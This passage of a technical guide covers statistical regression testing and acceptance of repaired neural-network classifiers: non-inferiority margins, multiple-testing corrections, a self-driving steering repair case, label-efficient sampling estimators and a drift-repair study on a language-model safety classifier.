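If a repair breaks five of the 100 test images in a cell and corrects one, accuracy in the cell falls by four points. With so few changed answers, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. The chance of a split at least as uneven as five to one is 2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶ ≈ 0.22, so the drop is not significant at the 5% level. Even with five broken and none corrected, the probability is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so no drop can be significant under the exact test when five or fewer answers change.

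A developer who accepts any repair without a significant drop in accuracy has an incentive to test on as few inputs as possible, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a drop. The rule also treats failing to detect a drop as evidence that there was none. A test on 100 images can find no significant drop even when the true drop is large, and readers need the confidence interval to see how large it could be.

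### Fixing a margin in advance

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the repair has done unacceptable harm, and the developer has to produce enough evidence to reject that. The steps are:

1. Before testing, choose a margin *δ*, the largest drop in accuracy that would be acceptable.
2. Run both models on the same *n* inputs and count *R* and *B*.
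3. Calculate the change in accuracy, *d* = (*R* − *B*)/*n*, and its standard error, SE = √(*R* + *B* − (*R* − *B*)²/*n*) / *n*.
4. Accept the repair only if *d* − 1.645 × SE is above −*δ*.

The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit. In case B, *d* is 0.12 points and the standard error is 0.096 points, so the lower limit is −0.04 points and the repair passes with a margin of 0.1 points. The repaired model is not significantly better than the old one, but the data are good evidence that it is at most 0.1 points worse. In the cell with 100 images, the lower limit is about −8 points, so the repair would fail with any reasonable margin, even though its drop was not statistically significant.

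The developer has to base the margin on the consequences of errors. A margin of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 1,000 extra errors per million digits, which may be acceptable for sorting post but not for reading cheques. The developer also has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could make it wide enough for any repair to pass.

Testing with a narrow margin also takes a lot of data. If a repair changes 0.92% of the answers, as in case B, but leaves true accuracy unchanged, the developer needs about 2,300 images for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.5 percentage points, and about 57,000 with a margin of 0.1. Case B passed at the narrower margin with only 10,000 images because its observed accuracy happened to go up.

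This test limits the net change, so a repair can pass it by correcting one input for each one it breaks. If broken answers matter in themselves, the developer should also cap the broken share. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work by Xie and colleagues that builds such a cap into training by requiring the negative flip rate to be zero or at most a given constant. A release test can apply the same kind of cap. The upper limit in case B is 0.55%, so the repair would meet a cap of 1% but not one of 0.5%.

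### What it means when nothing breaks

If a repair breaks none of the *n* formerly correct inputs in a test set, the formula for the standard error is useless, because it can give zero. The true broken share *p* can still be above zero. The chance of seeing no broken input is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and this falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 300 inputs broke, the developer can be 95% confident that the broken share is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs with none broken. With ten inputs, the approximation is rough, and the exact limit is 26%. In case A, none of the 9,911 formerly correct digits broke, so the limit is about 0.03%.

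The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. It also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample, so for generated inputs *n* should be closer to the number of seeds than to the number of variants.

### Testing many cells at once

Testing each cell of a 625-cell feature map at the 5% level would flag about 31 cells by chance after a completely harmless repair, if every test could reach a 5% false-alarm rate.

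The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cell would then need a probability below 0.00008, which the exact test reaches only when at least 15 answers change in the same direction. Many cells have fewer than 15 test images, so a developer should first merge cells into larger regions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which You et al. used to compare their 16 repair methods, is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the *m* regions by probability, smallest first, and finds the last region whose probability is no larger than its rank times 0.05/*m*. It then flags that region and all those before it. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged regions is at most 5%. With 25 regions, the thresholds are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. If the smallest probabilities are 0.001, 0.003 and 0.012 and none of the later ones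 is below its threshold, the procedure flags two regions, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first.

Both corrections make the tests less likely to flag a region, so they miss more real regressions. That is acceptable when the developer is deciding where to look first, but for a release decision it is safer to require every region to pass a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. These tests need no correction, because a repair that does unacceptable harm in one region has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing everywhere.

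Requiring every region to pass will often reject good repairs. If each of 25 regions has an independent 80% chance of passing, all 25 pass only 0.4% of the time. It makes more sense to choose three or four regions in advance, such as the target's neighbours and the classes most similar to the target class, and collect enough data for those. The developer can use the rest of the map to look for patterns worth investigating.

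### Separating the repair from chance and from the test code

The order of the training examples usually differs between fine-tuning runs, so two repairs with identical data and settings can break different inputs. In the comparison by You and colleagues, Arachne repaired an average of 5.4% of the failures on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points between runs, so a single run would have been a poor guide to how well the method works.

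To measure the damage the generated inputs cause, a developer can compare several repairs with several control runs that train further on the original data alone. Suppose that, of the test digits the classifier originally got right, five control runs get 36, 41, 33, 44 and 38 wrong, and five repairs get 40, 47, 39, 45 and 44 wrong. The averages are 38.4 and 43.0, so most of the damage would come from further training of any kind. The difference of 4.6 has a standard error of about 2.4, so the generated inputs may have added anywhere from zero to about ten errors.

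Counting how many runs break each digit also helps. A digit that breaks in one repair out of ten was probably already close to the boundary between two classes. If a digit breaks in nine repairs and in no control run, the network probably learned the mistake from the generated inputs.

These comparisons help to find the cause of a regression, but users receive only one of the networks. If that network misclassifies 47 digits that the original got right, users get all 47 errors, even if another run would have produced fewer. A developer can choose the run with the fewest such errors on validation data, then report its results on separate test data.

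The test code can cause apparent regressions too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept a video model's weights fixed and changed only the code that scored it. In each of the 506 tests, the model rated a physically possible video and an impossible one under four settings, and the code checked whether it rated the possible one as more plausible. The original code had mistakenly averaged zeros into some scores. Correcting this raised accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5%, with six tests improving and five getting worse. Three of those five went from passing under all four settings to failing under all four.

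A second change, to how much of each video the scoring used, raised accuracy from 48.5% to 51.1%, but 114 tests got worse and only 100 got better. Accuracy rose because it counted only tests with a clear majority among the four settings. The number of those tests fell from 470 to 442, while the number the model got right fell only from 228 to 226. A rule that accuracy must not fall would have accepted both changes.

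Before testing a repair, the developer should run the old model through the test code twice. If any answers differ between the two runs, the code or the hardware is adding noise. The developer should then run the old and new models with exactly the same code, image processing and number format, and check that both accuracies are measured on the same inputs.

### A steering model with half the error that left the road

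The self-driving version of DeepAtash shows how a repair can look better on average and still break what matters. In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zohdinasab and colleagues repaired DAVE-2, a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. It outputs a steering angle rather than a class label, and a failure is a road on which the car leaves its lane. They trained it on images from 40 random roads driven by the simulator's autopilot, and it then completed all ten random roads in the test set.

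The feature maps for this task combine properties of the road, such as its sharpest curve and number of turns, with properties of the driving, such as the car's average position in the lane and how much the steering angle varies. Because simulation is slow, DeepAtash-LR first simulates some roads and fits a surrogate model, a set of linear formulas that predict the car's behaviour from the shape of a road. It then simulates only the roads that the model predicts will fall in or beside the target cell. DeepAtash, which has no surrogate model, found no failing roads in or beside any of the three target cells on which the researchers compared the two tools.

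Ten-hour runs found an average of 5.3 failing roads in or beside the target cell. Zohdinasab and colleagues added 80% of the generated inputs to the original training data, trained DAVE-2 for 20 more epochs, and kept the other 20% for testing. They repeated the fine-tuning ten times for every run. Steering error here is the average squared difference between DAVE-2's steering angle and the correct one.

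| Feature pair | Steering error, ordinary roads | Success, ordinary roads | Success, generated roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, lane position | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0 → 0.75 |
| Curvature, number of turns | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 0 → 0.57 |
| Number of turns, steering variation | 0.0006 → 0.0003 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0 → 0.58 |

The repair clearly helped on the generated roads. On ordinary roads, the steering error halved for all three pairs, and Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that the tests on recorded images showed no sign of regression. But after the repair for curvature and number of turns, the car failed on 7% of the ordinary roads, up from none before the repair.

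Both results can be true because they measure different things. The steering error is an average over many images, most of which probably show easy stretches of road, but a single bad stretch is enough to put the car out of its lane. In a simulated drive, each steering angle also affects the next camera image, so a small error can move the car to a position that is rare in the recorded images, where the next error may be larger.

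Zohdinasab and colleagues describe the success rates after the repair as "statistically comparable" to the perfect score before it. The old network had completed every test road, so every later failure is an input that the repair broke, and there were no old failures to fix in return. A drop from 1.00 to 0.93 would also fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin at any sample size, because the estimated drop is seven points.

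Ten roads are too few to give strong evidence that repair did or did not make the network worse. The old network's perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. An exact McNemar test comparing the old network with one repaired network on these roads would show no significant drop even if the repaired car left its lane on five of them.

The repaired networks could also differ widely from one another despite the average of 0.93. The paper does not give the number of networks behind each average or the success rate of each one. If there were ten, and the researchers used the same rank-based test as in their other comparisons, a non-significant result would mean that at most three networks had any failures. The average implies seven failures in total, so at least one network would have failed on three or more of its ten roads. Most repairs would then be harmless and a few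 would be dangerous, and the developer would need to know which kind they had.

Shorter descriptions of the result are also more favourable. The paper's detailed account reports "minimal regression" in completing the driving task, while its summary says the repair improved the network "without compromising its success rate". Zohdinasab's thesis mentions "no significant regressions" in the chapter but drops the word "significant" in the abstract. The abstract does not mention that one of the repaired versions had more difficulty on ordinary roads than before.

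The experiment had no control run with 20 more epochs on the original data, so we can't tell whether the generated roads caused the failures or the extra training would have caused them anyway. A better test would have included that control, used several hundred ordinary roads, and reported the results for each network and road. Simulation time limits testing, but the ten-hour budget that went to finding five failing roads could also have allowed more test drives.

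### Searching for broken inputs

A fixed test set can reveal only regressions on the inputs it contains. The developer can also search for new inputs that the old model classifies correctly and the new one misclassifies. As *DiffGAN* (2024) describes it, the tool DRFuzz (2023) does this by applying various mutation rules to seed inputs, favouring the rules that are more likely to expose such differences.

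*DiffGAN* presents a later generator of images on which two models disagree. It compares this generator with a version of DRFuzz altered to keep every disagreement, whichever model was right. A third tool, DFlare, produced significantly less varied inputs than either of them. DRFuzz's original criterion is better for testing a repair, because disagreements also include inputs that the repaired model now gets right.

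DeepAtash needs only small changes to search for regressions in a chosen cell. The search would look for inputs in the cell that have a positive margin for the old model, meaning it classifies them correctly, and a margin as far below zero as possible for the new one. The cells next to the target are good places to start, with seeds from several classes. After a repair that used only 5s, seeds showing a 3 or a 6 are the most likely to reveal whether the classifier now predicts "5" too often.

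The condition on the old model removes some of the false failures that ordinary searches report. If a change turns a 5 into a clear 3, the old model will usually read it as a 3, and the search will discard it. But if the old model misreads the new 3 as a 5 and the repaired model reads it correctly, the search will report a failure where the repair actually fixed one. People therefore still have to check the labels.

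A long enough search will probably find some broken inputs after almost any update, so the number found is not an estimate of how often users will meet them. It becomes informative when compared with the result of the same search on a control network that had only extra training. If an hour of searching finds 60 broken digits in the repaired network and 55 in the control, the generated inputs are not the main problem, but if it finds only five in the control, they probably are. The classes and cells that the broken digits come from can then suggest what to add to the training data.

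When running or labelling many tests would take too much time or money, a developer can start with the ones most likely to reveal a regression. *RiskBlend* (2026) ranks existing test inputs by several risk signals so that developers find regressions early.

### Which test sets to keep

Because different tests detect different regressions, a developer should set aside several collections before starting the repair:

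| Test set | Contents | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The original test set without any images used as seeds | Accuracy within the margin, broken share below the cap |
| Neighbouring cells | Inputs of all classes from the cells around the target | Accuracy within the margin for the cells combined |
| Confusable classes | Other classes with the target features, and inputs the old model only just got right | No more broken inputs than the cap allows |
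| Critical cases | Known inputs on which an error would do serious harm | No broken inputs |

The original set remains the best check on common inputs, but it contains few images near the target. The neighbouring cells provide more, and can include both real images and generated inputs that the old model got right.

To count repaired and broken inputs in a large unlabelled collection, a developer can run the original and repaired models on all of it and label only the inputs on which they disagree. An input that gets the same answer from both models has been neither repaired nor broken. If the models differ on 100 of 10,000 digits, people need to label only those 100. The counts are exact if the labels are right, but the overall accuracy remains unknown.

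The old model's margins can help in choosing the third set, since inputs with small margins are more likely to break, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* notes. A developer might take all the digits that the old model got right with a margin below 0.2. Some of these will break after any further training, so the developer should base the cap on breakages on control runs rather than set it at zero.

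A limit of zero is right only for critical cases, such as a stop sign that a vehicle must never miss. Passing means only that these inputs are safe. Under the 3/*n* bound, a short list gives little information about other inputs. The list should stay out of the training data, or a pass may only mean that the network has memorised it. Broken inputs found in earlier repairs are good candidates for the list, once people have confirmed their labels.

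## Accepting the repaired classifier on fresh operational data

Regression tests compare the old and new classifiers on inputs the developer selected. The decision to release also depends on how often the repaired classifier will be right on the inputs users now send. To measure that, the developer needs operational inputs that were not used to choose the target cell, fine-tune the classifier or pick the best version.

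### Why the generated test set cannot supply the figure

In the digit example, the old classifier got 40% of the thin, left-leaning digits right in operation. It scores 0% on a generated test set because the set contains only inputs it gets wrong. That score is 40 points too low, and there is no reason to trust the repaired classifier's score on the same set more. If the repaired classifier scores 97%, its accuracy on thin, left-leaning digits from users could be 90% or 60%.

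Weighting can't solve this because, although it can correct for inputs that appear too often, it can't make up for inputs that can never appear in the sample. The missing inputs are the 40% of the cell that the old classifier got right, which are the only ones there that the repair could break. The generated inputs also depend on the seeds and mutations, so they may be common where users' digits are rare. Guerriero and colleagues argued in 2021 that the number of failures found by such tests is only an indirect and inaccurate measure of accuracy in operation.

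### Random samples

The simplest remedy is to label *n* operational inputs drawn at random. The share the classifier gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy *a*, meaning that the estimate would equal *a* on average over many samples. The standard error of this estimate is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 96.4%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 96.4% from 87.2% but not from 95%.

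Small random samples are less useful when errors are rare. Guerriero and colleagues drew 30 random samples to estimate the accuracy of a digit classifier that was 99.05% accurate. Eighteen of them contained no errors, which gave an estimate of 100%. At that accuracy, a random sample of 50 inputs has a 62% chance of containing no errors.

A sample without errors can still support a claim about minimum accuracy, by the same calculation as for a test in which nothing breaks. If the repaired classifier gets all 59 random operational inputs from the target cell right, the developer can claim at least 95% accuracy there with 95% confidence, because a classifier with lower accuracy would get all 59 right with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. With 58 inputs the limit would be 0.051, which is just too high. The cell makes up 20% of operational inputs, so about 295 unlabelled inputs should supply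 the 59, and a program can pick them out by measuring slant and boldness.

A classifier with 90% accuracy in the cell, like the repaired one in the example, would almost never pass this test, and one with 99% accuracy would pass only 55% of the time. Allowing one error requires 93 inputs and raises the second classifier's chance of passing to 76%. Allowing two requires 124 inputs and raises it to 87%. The developer has to fix the sample size and the number of errors allowed before labelling, because extending the sample after every error would give a poor classifier several chances to pass.

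If the developer wants the accuracy in the cell as well as overall, it makes sense to sample the two parts separately. With 100 labels from the cell and 100 from elsewhere, the overall estimate is

0.20 × accuracy in the cell + 0.80 × accuracy elsewhere.

Its standard error is still about 1.3 points, but the standard error for the cell alone falls to 3 points, from the 4.7 given by the 40 or so cell inputs in an ordinary random sample of 200.

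### Sampling likely errors more often

A developer can also choose inputs in proportion to how likely they look to be wrong, then correct for the choice. If every draw picks input *i* with probability *π*ᵢ from *N* operational inputs, an unbiased estimate of the error rate is

*ê* = (1/*n*) × Σ *z*ᵢ/(*N π*ᵢ),

where *z*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets the input wrong and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.

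Suppose the classifier has low confidence on 1,000 of 10,000 operational inputs and misclassifies 300 of them, along with 60 of the other 9,000. The true error rate is 3.6%. The developer draws 200 inputs, half from each group. This sample should contain about 31 errors, compared with about 7 in a random sample of the same size, so its uncorrected error rate would be about 15%. The formula counts each low-confidence error as 0.2 and each high-confidence error as 1.8, so on average the estimate is (30 × 0.2 + 0.67 × 1.8)/200 = 3.6%. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a random sample of 200. A random sample would need about 450 inputs to reach the same standard error.

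The correction works only if every input has some chance of being selected. It also gives great weight to errors among the confident answers, and a single one adds 0.9 points to the estimate.

In *DeepSample*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024) compared eight sampling methods, including their own earlier DeepEST. With 200 labels on MNIST and confidence guiding the selection, DeepEST found an average of 80.5 errors, compared with 14.6 for random sampling, but its accuracy estimates were less precise than those of most other methods. SUPS and RHC-S, which draw inputs in proportion to their apparent risk, found about 70 errors and estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling. On CIFAR-100, where the networks are often confidently wrong, random sampling gave better estimates than SUPS or RHC-S. Confidence is also a risky guide after a repair, because fine-tuning on slanted 5s may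 leave the classifier confident about slanted 3s that it now misclassifies.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested 13 sampling strategies on 17 models that classify program code. Low confidence and similar signs of uncertainty helped most in finding failures, while measures based on a network's internal layers were more reliable for estimating accuracy. The results varied a lot between tasks, so a developer can't assume that the best strategy on an image benchmark will also be best for another task. The paper's table also lists all 13 strategies as unbiased, although two use an estimator that the paper describes as accepting a little bias in return for more stable results.

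Sampling likely errors helps most when the classifier is accurate and its confidence is informative. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the inputs into groups and favour likely errors within each group. On MNIST, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random ones. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier made many more errors, 200 labels matched about 330 random ones. Grouping also gave some protection when likely errors were poorly predicted. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without groups did slightly worse than random sampling, and adding groups made it 1.65 times as efficient.

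Developers who label inputs one at a time, with each label influencing which input comes next, can use a correction called LURE, described in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). For developers who have a second model, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds that model's predictions of where the classifier will fail. Developers then need labels only to measure the error in those predictions, which takes fewer labels and keeps the estimate unbiased.

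All these corrections need known selection probabilities. If they are unknown, the developer has to estimate weights by comparing the labelled inputs with the unlabelled ones, as *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) does for partly labelled recordings. Such weights would not correct the bias in a sample of user complaints, because users complain when the answer is wrong. The sample would overstate the error rate even if its digits had the same mix of slants as the operational data.

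### Methods that only find failures

In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) rank unlabelled inputs by the chance that a fine-tuned model gets them wrong. They train a separate model to do this, using the outputs of the old and fine-tuned models and the differences between them. They expect more errors where the two models disagree, because fine-tuning has moved the boundary between classes there. In tests on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, where only 1% to 10% of the inputs could be labelled, MetaSel found more errors than ten other methods. Its average improvement over the methods that usually came second was 28% to 56%.

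After a targeted repair, disagreement between the original and repaired classifiers may be a weaker sign that the repaired one is wrong. In the digit example, the repair corrects 1,000 answers per 10,000 operational inputs and breaks 80, so 93% of these changes are improvements. MetaSel also uses other signals and might still work here, but its tests covered ordinary adaptation to new data, not repairs with generated failures.

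*RiskBlend* looks specifically for broken inputs. Its score for each input combines four signals:

- how near the input is to known broken inputs in a labelled validation set,
- how much the predicted probability has changed,
- whether the prediction has crossed or approached the boundary between classes,
- how much the nearby training data have changed.

The validation set also determines the weight of each signal. The evaluation score measures how early the broken inputs appear in the ranking, where 1 is nearly ideal and a random order scores about 0.5. RiskBlend averaged between 0.86 and 0.96 on four datasets and beat four other methods in all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and type of update.

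But the comparison omitted a simpler approach, which is to label only the inputs on which the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 10% of inputs, labelling those first in random order would score about 0.95. RiskBlend would have to beat that score to justify its use. RiskBlend also covers only tabular data, and images would need other signals.

When a repair targets one cell, the features already narrow the search for broken answers. In the digit example, the only answers outside the target cell that change correctness are the 80 that the repair breaks. A developer who labels the inputs outside the cell on which the original and repaired classifiers disagree would find all 80 with few wasted labels. A real repair would also correct some answers there, but probably not many.

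| Method | Where the labels go | Unbiased accuracy estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any operational input | Yes |
| Separate samples by cell | A fixed number in each cell | Yes, after weighting by the cells' shares |
| SUPS, RHC-S | Likely errors, more often | Yes, after correction |
| DeepEST | Likely errors, adjusted as labels arrive | Yes, but less precise |
| Stratified importance sampling | Likely errors within each group | Yes, after correction |
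| MetaSel | Inputs with the highest estimated chance of error | No |
| RiskBlend | Inputs that the update most likely broke | No |

MetaSel and RiskBlend select the top-ranked inputs, so most inputs have no chance of selection and the resulting bias cannot be corrected. A developer should keep results from these methods separate from the sample used to estimate accuracy.

### When the gain outweighs the loss

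The repair in the digit example raises accuracy in the target cell from 40% to 90% and lowers it elsewhere from 99% to 98%. If the cell's share of the inputs is *q*, overall accuracy changes by 50*q* − (1 − *q*) percentage points, so the repair improves it only when *q* is above 1/51, or about 2%.

| Cell's share of inputs | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (development) | 98.4% | 97.9% | −0.5 points |
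| 2% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.0 points |
| 5% | 96.1% | 97.6% | +1.6 points |
| 20% (operation) | 87.2% | 96.4% | +9.2 points |

The decision therefore does not depend on the exact share. If the developer has overestimated it and the cell makes up only 5% of what users send, the repair still helps. A release rule based only on the original test set would reject the repair.

Errors may also differ in how much harm they do. At a share of 20%, each new error elsewhere would have to do 12.5 times as much harm as an error in the cell to cancel the benefit. That is unlikely for misread postcodes but easy to imagine for misread road signs.

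Suppose the same percentages describe a road-sign classifier, and all 80 broken inputs are stop signs, which make up 2% of the inputs. Accuracy on stop signs would fall from 99% to 59%, while overall accuracy would still rise from 87.2% to 96.4%. The developer should therefore set a separate minimum accuracy for a critical class and reject any repair that falls below it, whatever its overall accuracy. Under the 3/*n* bound, showing at least 99% accuracy on that class takes about 300 random inputs from it without an error.

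A regression is easier to accept when the new errors are spread over many classes, do little harm and are easy for users to correct. It should also fall within a margin that the developer set before testing, as in a non-inferiority test. But the evidence for the loss is usually weaker than the evidence for the gain. Among 200 random operational inputs, the repair in the digit example would correct about 20 answers and break one or two, which is enough to show that accuracy has risen but not which classes have become less accurate. If a critical class has become less accurate, the developer can send only inputs from the target cell to the repaired classifier, or add examples of that class and fine-tune again.

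A second attempt needs fresh labels for the final decision, because the developer has already used the first set to reject a version.

### Repairing a safety classifier under simulated drift

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) follows a safety classifier through the whole cycle of alarm, repair and acceptance. The classifier reads a user's message and a language model's reply, and is meant to block the pair if it is unsafe. Its recall is the share of unsafe pairs it blocks, and its over-blocking rate is the share of safe pairs it blocks.

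They simulated drift for Llama-Guard-3, a widely used safety classifier, using ten families of harm, such as fraud and disinformation. In each episode, pairs from one family gradually entered the ordinary traffic, up to 30%. They ran ten random seeds for each family, for a total of 100 episodes. When a monitor raised an alarm, an audit supplied 300 labelled pairs with the same mix of harmful and ordinary traffic as at that moment. Another language model provided the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of the pairs in this dataset.

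The usual repair left the classifier unchanged and refitted a probe, a small model that reads the classifier's internal state, estimates whether each verdict is wrong and reverses those that probably are. The result was then tested on a separate set of 300 labelled pairs, called the gate. It was accepted if recall was at most 5 points below its level before the drift and over-blocking was at most 5 points above its own earlier level. If the repair failed, another 300 labels were available for refitting, up to 1,200 in all.

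Within this budget, 79 of the 100 episodes passed, 64 of them after one audit. This pass rate overstates what refitting achieved. In 35 of the 79, recall was no higher than with the old probe, so the old probe had already met the recall requirement. The gate also stayed the same for later attempts, so retried episodes had extra chances to pass by luck.

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier itself for only one episode, in which 3,720 labels had not been enough for the probe to pass. They used 480 labelled pairs and repeated the training with five seeds. Recall rose by an average of 6.3 points, from 76.3% to 82.5%. On a larger evaluation set of 2,820 pairs, where the limits were at least 76.05% recall and at most 6.92% over-blocking, the results were:

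| System | Recall | Over-blocking | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.67% | Yes |
| Original with refitted probe | 78.4% | 3.25% | Yes |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80.3–85.2% | 6.54–8.46% | In one seed of five |
| Fine-tuned with refitted probe | 79.2% | 3.25% | In all five seeds |

Fine-tuning made the classifier more likely to label a pair "unsafe", and in four of five seeds it blocked too many safe pairs. Refitting the probe after a fresh audit of 300 labels brought this back within the limit but lost much of the gain in recall.

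The table also shows that the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge in an appendix that the original classifier with a refitted probe passed on the larger set. Fine-tuning plus a probe caught only about five more of the 573 unsafe pairs. The earlier gate contained only 47 unsafe pairs, so one pair changed recall by 2.1 points and the standard error was about 6 points. A system with a true recall of 78.4% would fail such a gate about a third of the time.

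The update had small side effects on old traffic. On 1,290 pairs from outside the episode, it broke 4 to 8 correct answers and fixed 3 to 8 wrong ones for each seed.

The 480 training pairs were a labelled sample of the drifted traffic. They included both safe and unsafe pairs, many of which the classifier already got right. DeepAtash supplies only failures, so the study doesn't test repair with generated failures. When the generated failures all come from one class, a separate limit on the opposite error is probably at least as important as in this study.

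### Staged release, rollback and the next shift

Even a good acceptance test covers only the inputs that users have sent so far, so a cautious developer can first run the repaired classifier alongside the old one without showing its answers to users, and label a sample of the inputs on which the two disagree. The repaired classifier can then answer a small share of requests, such as 5%, and later all of them if no serious problem appears. The old classifier should keep running in the background for a while so the developer can compare the two on the same inputs.

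The conditions for rolling back to the old classifier also have to be set in advance. One error on a known critical case might justify rollback, but a few extra errors on ordinary digits should not, because rollback would also bring back the old failures, which in the example number 1,200 per 10,000 inputs, compared with 200 after the repair. Checking every week increases the chance of a false alarm, as testing many cells does, so each check needs a stricter threshold than 5%.

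Monitoring without labels can give early warning of the next shift. Sandoval and Topcu's monitor counts verdicts that the probe marks as doubtful. In a separate experiment, it detected all ten families of harm in every run, typically when they made up 11.5% of the traffic, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A standard test for changes in the classifier's scores also detected every family, slightly later but with no false alarms.

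Such monitors can miss a shift. Sandoval and Topcu introduced several families in succession and reset the monitor after each repair. In two of the five sequences, the last family set off no alarm. They audited only after an alarm, so they had no labels to show whether the missed families did any harm. Labelling samples at regular intervals avoids relying on alarms, and the method of Marsigli and Lopez de Haro suits this because it selects each batch in one step.

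For a repair aimed at one cell, the developer should also track how often each cell occurs, which needs no labels. A cell that is becoming common is a candidate for the next labelled sample and perhaps the next repair. The developer should watch the repaired cell too, because if thin, left-leaning digits fall below about 2% of the inputs, the old classifier becomes more accurate than the repaired one again.
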